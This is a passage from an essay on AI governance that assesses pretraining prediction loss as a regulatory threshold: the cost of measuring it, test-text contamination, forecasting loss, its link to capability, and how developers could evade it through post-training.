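Measuring prediction loss takes little computation. Running a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 million tokens takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, a five-millionth of the European threshold. Finding suitable test text is more difficult, because published text soon ends up in training data. An agency would need fresh text for each round of tests, and some texts are harder to predict than others. It could correct for these differences by running the same few reference models on every new text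 and setting the threshold relative to their results.

Loss is better on timing than any other property of a trained model considered so far, because developers can forecast it from smaller runs, watch it fall during training and stop before it reaches a limit. Proving that a developer intended to reach a certain loss would still be harder than proving that it intended to use a certain amount of compute.

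Prediction loss is more closely related to capability than the norms or the parameter count are, and Kaplan considers it far more informative than total training compute. But a legislator would still have to choose a specific loss as the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss, and Pachocki's uncertainty about the range from 0.68 to 0.70 suggests that this has not changed.

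A limit based on prediction loss is weakest against evasion. An auditor can undo some of the tricks, but auditing the base model will not reveal what later training adds. If a company applied heavy reinforcement learning to someone else's open-weight base model, the product would have exactly the same pretraining loss as the original, however much more it could do.
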